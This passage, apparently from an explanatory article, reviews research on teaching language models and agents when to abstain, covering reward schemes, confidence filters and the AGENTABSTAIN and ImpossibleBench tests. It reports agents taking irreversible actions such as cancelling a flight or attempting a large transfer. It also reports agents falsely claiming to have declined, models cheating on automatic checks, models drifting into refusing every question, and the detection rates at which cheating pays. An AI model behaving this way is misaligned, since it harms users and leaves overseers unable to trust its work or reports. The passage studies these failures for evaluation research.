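Developers can also use the scoring rule in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards. The first gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

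The training procedure samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. Under the second reward, the average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. Abstaining earns 0, which is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question. If four replies are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely.

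The change happens where right and wrong answers are equally common, so the reward trains the model to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. The formula gives the same threshold for a penalty of 1 and a credit of 0. Under the first reward, an abstention always scores the same as a mistake, so training never favors one over the other. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing under that reward.

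The table shows average results on four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the model that never abstains is the best of the three. Compared with it, the model that may abstain gives 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If both models would be equally accurate when answering every question, about 21% of the withheld answers would have been right, well below the 50% threshold.

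The results were worse on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, whose questions require several steps. The model that could abstain was right on 15.0% and wrong on 15.9%, so it scored slightly below a model that never answers. It still did far better than the other trained model, which was wrong on 73.7%.

A confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering is too low for a medical service and too high for someone who wants crossword suggestions. Developers can change the threshold by changing the credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a credit of 2t − 1 gives a threshold of t, so a threshold of 0.9 requires a credit of 0.8. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which Wu and colleagues used this formula.

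Pan and colleagues instead propose a credit for abstaining that varies with the question. If p is the share of the model's attempted answers to a question that are right, the credit is 1 − 2p, which is 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. The threshold for answering is still fixed at 0.5, because answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 − 2p only when p is above 0.5. Pan and colleagues nevertheless present the credit as a way to avoid a fixed threshold.

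The variable credit changes how much better one choice scores than the other. When p is 0.25, answering is worth −0.5 points, and abstaining is better by 0.5 points under the fixed credit and by 1 point under the variable one. A larger difference could help a model learn faster, but it doesn't make the model more cautious about an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

The simplest version also lowered accuracy, from 67.1% to 66.3%. On hard questions, the extra credit for abstaining raised the group's average, so the few right answers stood out less and the model learned less from them. Pan and colleagues therefore add the adjustment only after comparing the replies with the average.

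The gains are too small to show that the new method works. It had a better abstention score than the fixed credit on 17 of 31 question sets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

### When a model stops answering

A reward that permits abstention can teach a model never to answer. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which this happened. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0. If a model early in training is right on only 20% of its attempts, answering scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so always abstaining raises the score even though some of the questions are easy for the model.

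A model's habit of abstaining can become permanent. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all receive the same reward, so none is better than the average and training changes nothing. The model then never tries an answer that would show it could now succeed. A surgeon who stops attempting an operation has the same difficulty finding out whether their results would have improved.

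The model also learns nothing about the threshold when every reply in a group attempts an answer. Terven and colleagues point out that raising the threshold then subtracts the same amount from every reward, and comparing each reward with the group's average cancels the change. The model can still learn which answers are right from such a group, but it learns how sure it needs to be only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

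Teaching the threshold by example has had mixed results too. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5 it then answered 31% of questions. It should have answered more at 0.3, a threshold not in the examples, but it answered only 17%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added a line asking for a short reply, it answered more than 93%.

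A later version trained on four thresholds did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one. It also scored above zero at two thresholds not used in its training. But the line about short replies again made it answer 93% of the time. Moon trained this version only once, and on more examples than the first version, so the number of thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

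### Leaving the decision to a separate filter

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, another program can apply it instead. The model always produces an answer, and the program shows it only if the estimated chance that it is right is above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown.

The simplest filter prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, takes the probability the model assigns to "true", and corrects that probability using questions with known answers. In Moon's main test, this filter let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it clearly did better than the instruction to say "I abstain", but it made little difference at the other two thresholds.

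Those figures depend on correcting the probabilities with the same kind of question that the filter is later applied to. Moon corrected them on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and then applied the filter to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter let through 29% of answers and scored lower than never answering, because the same confidence corresponded to a different accuracy on PopQA.

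Terven and colleagues compared training the model to abstain with training a filter. They tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which they had used when training it to abstain. Their learned filter was a second version of the model, trained on 8,000 examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over both thresholds. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0.

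| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the question | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Never answering | 0% | none | 0 |

The learned filter passed more answers than the simple one and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where the simple filter passed two of the 2,000 answers and the learned filter passed 20.9%. Almost 89% of those were right, just above the required 85%.

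Training the model itself gave no clear benefit over the simpler training methods in the study. For example, a reward that depended on the stated threshold raised the average score by 0.036 compared with a fixed reward, but the 99% confidence interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the fixed reward scored higher in one of the three training runs. The 12 runs for training the model took about 24 hours of computing, compared with about two hours for the three runs of the learned filter. Longer training might have changed the result.

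Neither filter did well on a second dataset, NQ-Open, without further adjustment. At a threshold of 0.65, only about 54% of the answers the learned filter let through were correct. Its average score was −0.012, better than the simple filter's −0.031 but below the score for never answering.

Some of that shortfall may come from the grading. The grader accepted only answers that matched a list. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies by hand, they found 40 right answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these brought the learned filter's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the answers were worth giving. The reviewed replies were not a random sample, so they give no basis for correcting the remaining scores.

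### Agents that take actions

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or moving files. A question-answering model can decide once whether to reply, but an agent may discover a reason to stop after it has already changed something. In one test, agents had to cancel a flight and rebook a seat under contradictory instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the imaginary customer without a flight.

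That example comes from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. The second task might leave out which patient the user means, or a file might turn out to carry a label forbidding its deletion. Asking the user for clarification counts as declining.

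An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses at random without looking at the task scores at most 25% on average. This rule keeps an idle agent from scoring well, and no one has to decide how much credit to give for abstaining.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the most pairs correctly (59.5%), followed closely by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and GPT-4o handled the fewest (33.0%). On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at declining them.

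When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. Agents declined about as often on tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file (63%), as on tasks that only asked for information (62%).

Liu and colleagues divide what happened on the tasks that agents should have declined into four outcomes.

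| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Held back but didn't say so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

Only the first outcome counts as a success. Silent inaction does no direct damage, but the user may think the task is finished or not learn what needs fixing. Similarly, if a surgeon doesn't act on a referral and tells no one, nobody knows to look for another surgeon.

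Counting silence as a failure could have made cautious but uncommunicative models look worse than they were. The rule affected some models more than others, and Kimi K2.5 held back silently in 37.6% of its runs. Giving partial credit for silence left the ranking essentially unchanged, so the rule affects how safe a model appears more than where it ranks.

Some agents avoided harm only by luck. Three models tried to send a $5 million transfer that they should have questioned, and it failed because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Judged only by completed transfers, these runs would have looked harmless.

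The pair score treats a needless refusal and a wrongful action as equally bad, which hides a large difference between the top two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 9.5% of the tasks it should complete and 34.6% of those it should decline. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 23.5% and 21.0%.

Suppose failing to decline is ten times as bad as failing to complete a task. If 2% of a company's tasks should be declined, Gemini's expected loss per task is (0.98 × 0.095) + (0.02 × 0.346 × 10) = 0.16, compared with 0.27 for Claude. If 20% should be declined, Claude's expected loss is lower, at 0.61 to Gemini's 0.77. The two losses are equal when the share is about 9%. This assumes that every failure to decline is equally harmful, although some were only silent inaction.

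The test has weaknesses. Language models wrote the tasks, although three reviewers each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be sound. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the agents' replies even though it was one of the 17 models tested. It agreed with a majority of human reviewers on 97% of the replies they checked, and it showed no sign of favoring models from its own company. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

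### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Programming tests usually score an agent by whether its code passes a set of automatic checks. An agent that declines the task and reports a problem with it gets the same score as one whose code fails. When the task is impossible, an agent can earn credit only by getting past the checks without doing the work.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models cheat on programming tasks. It alters the tasks so that they can't be completed as described, so any pass must involve cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often than weaker ones. Stronger models may just be better at finding ways around a check, so this doesn't show that they are more willing to cheat.

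Giving an agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible would let it score honestly, but cheating could still score more. Suppose cheating earns 1 point when undetected and loses 1 when detected, and the examiner detects a share d of cases. Cheating then scores (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d on average. If a report earns nothing, it scores higher than cheating only when the examiner catches more than half of the cheating. If a report earns half a point, catching more than a quarter is enough.

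If an agent earns one point for completing a task, nothing for a failed attempt, and half a point whenever it reports that a task is impossible, it would score higher on average by calling a task impossible whenever it had less than an even chance of completing it honestly. The examiner can prevent this by giving the half point only when the task really is impossible, which is easy to determine in a test that includes both solvable and impossible versions of each task. An employer who receives such a report about real work would have to check whether it was true.
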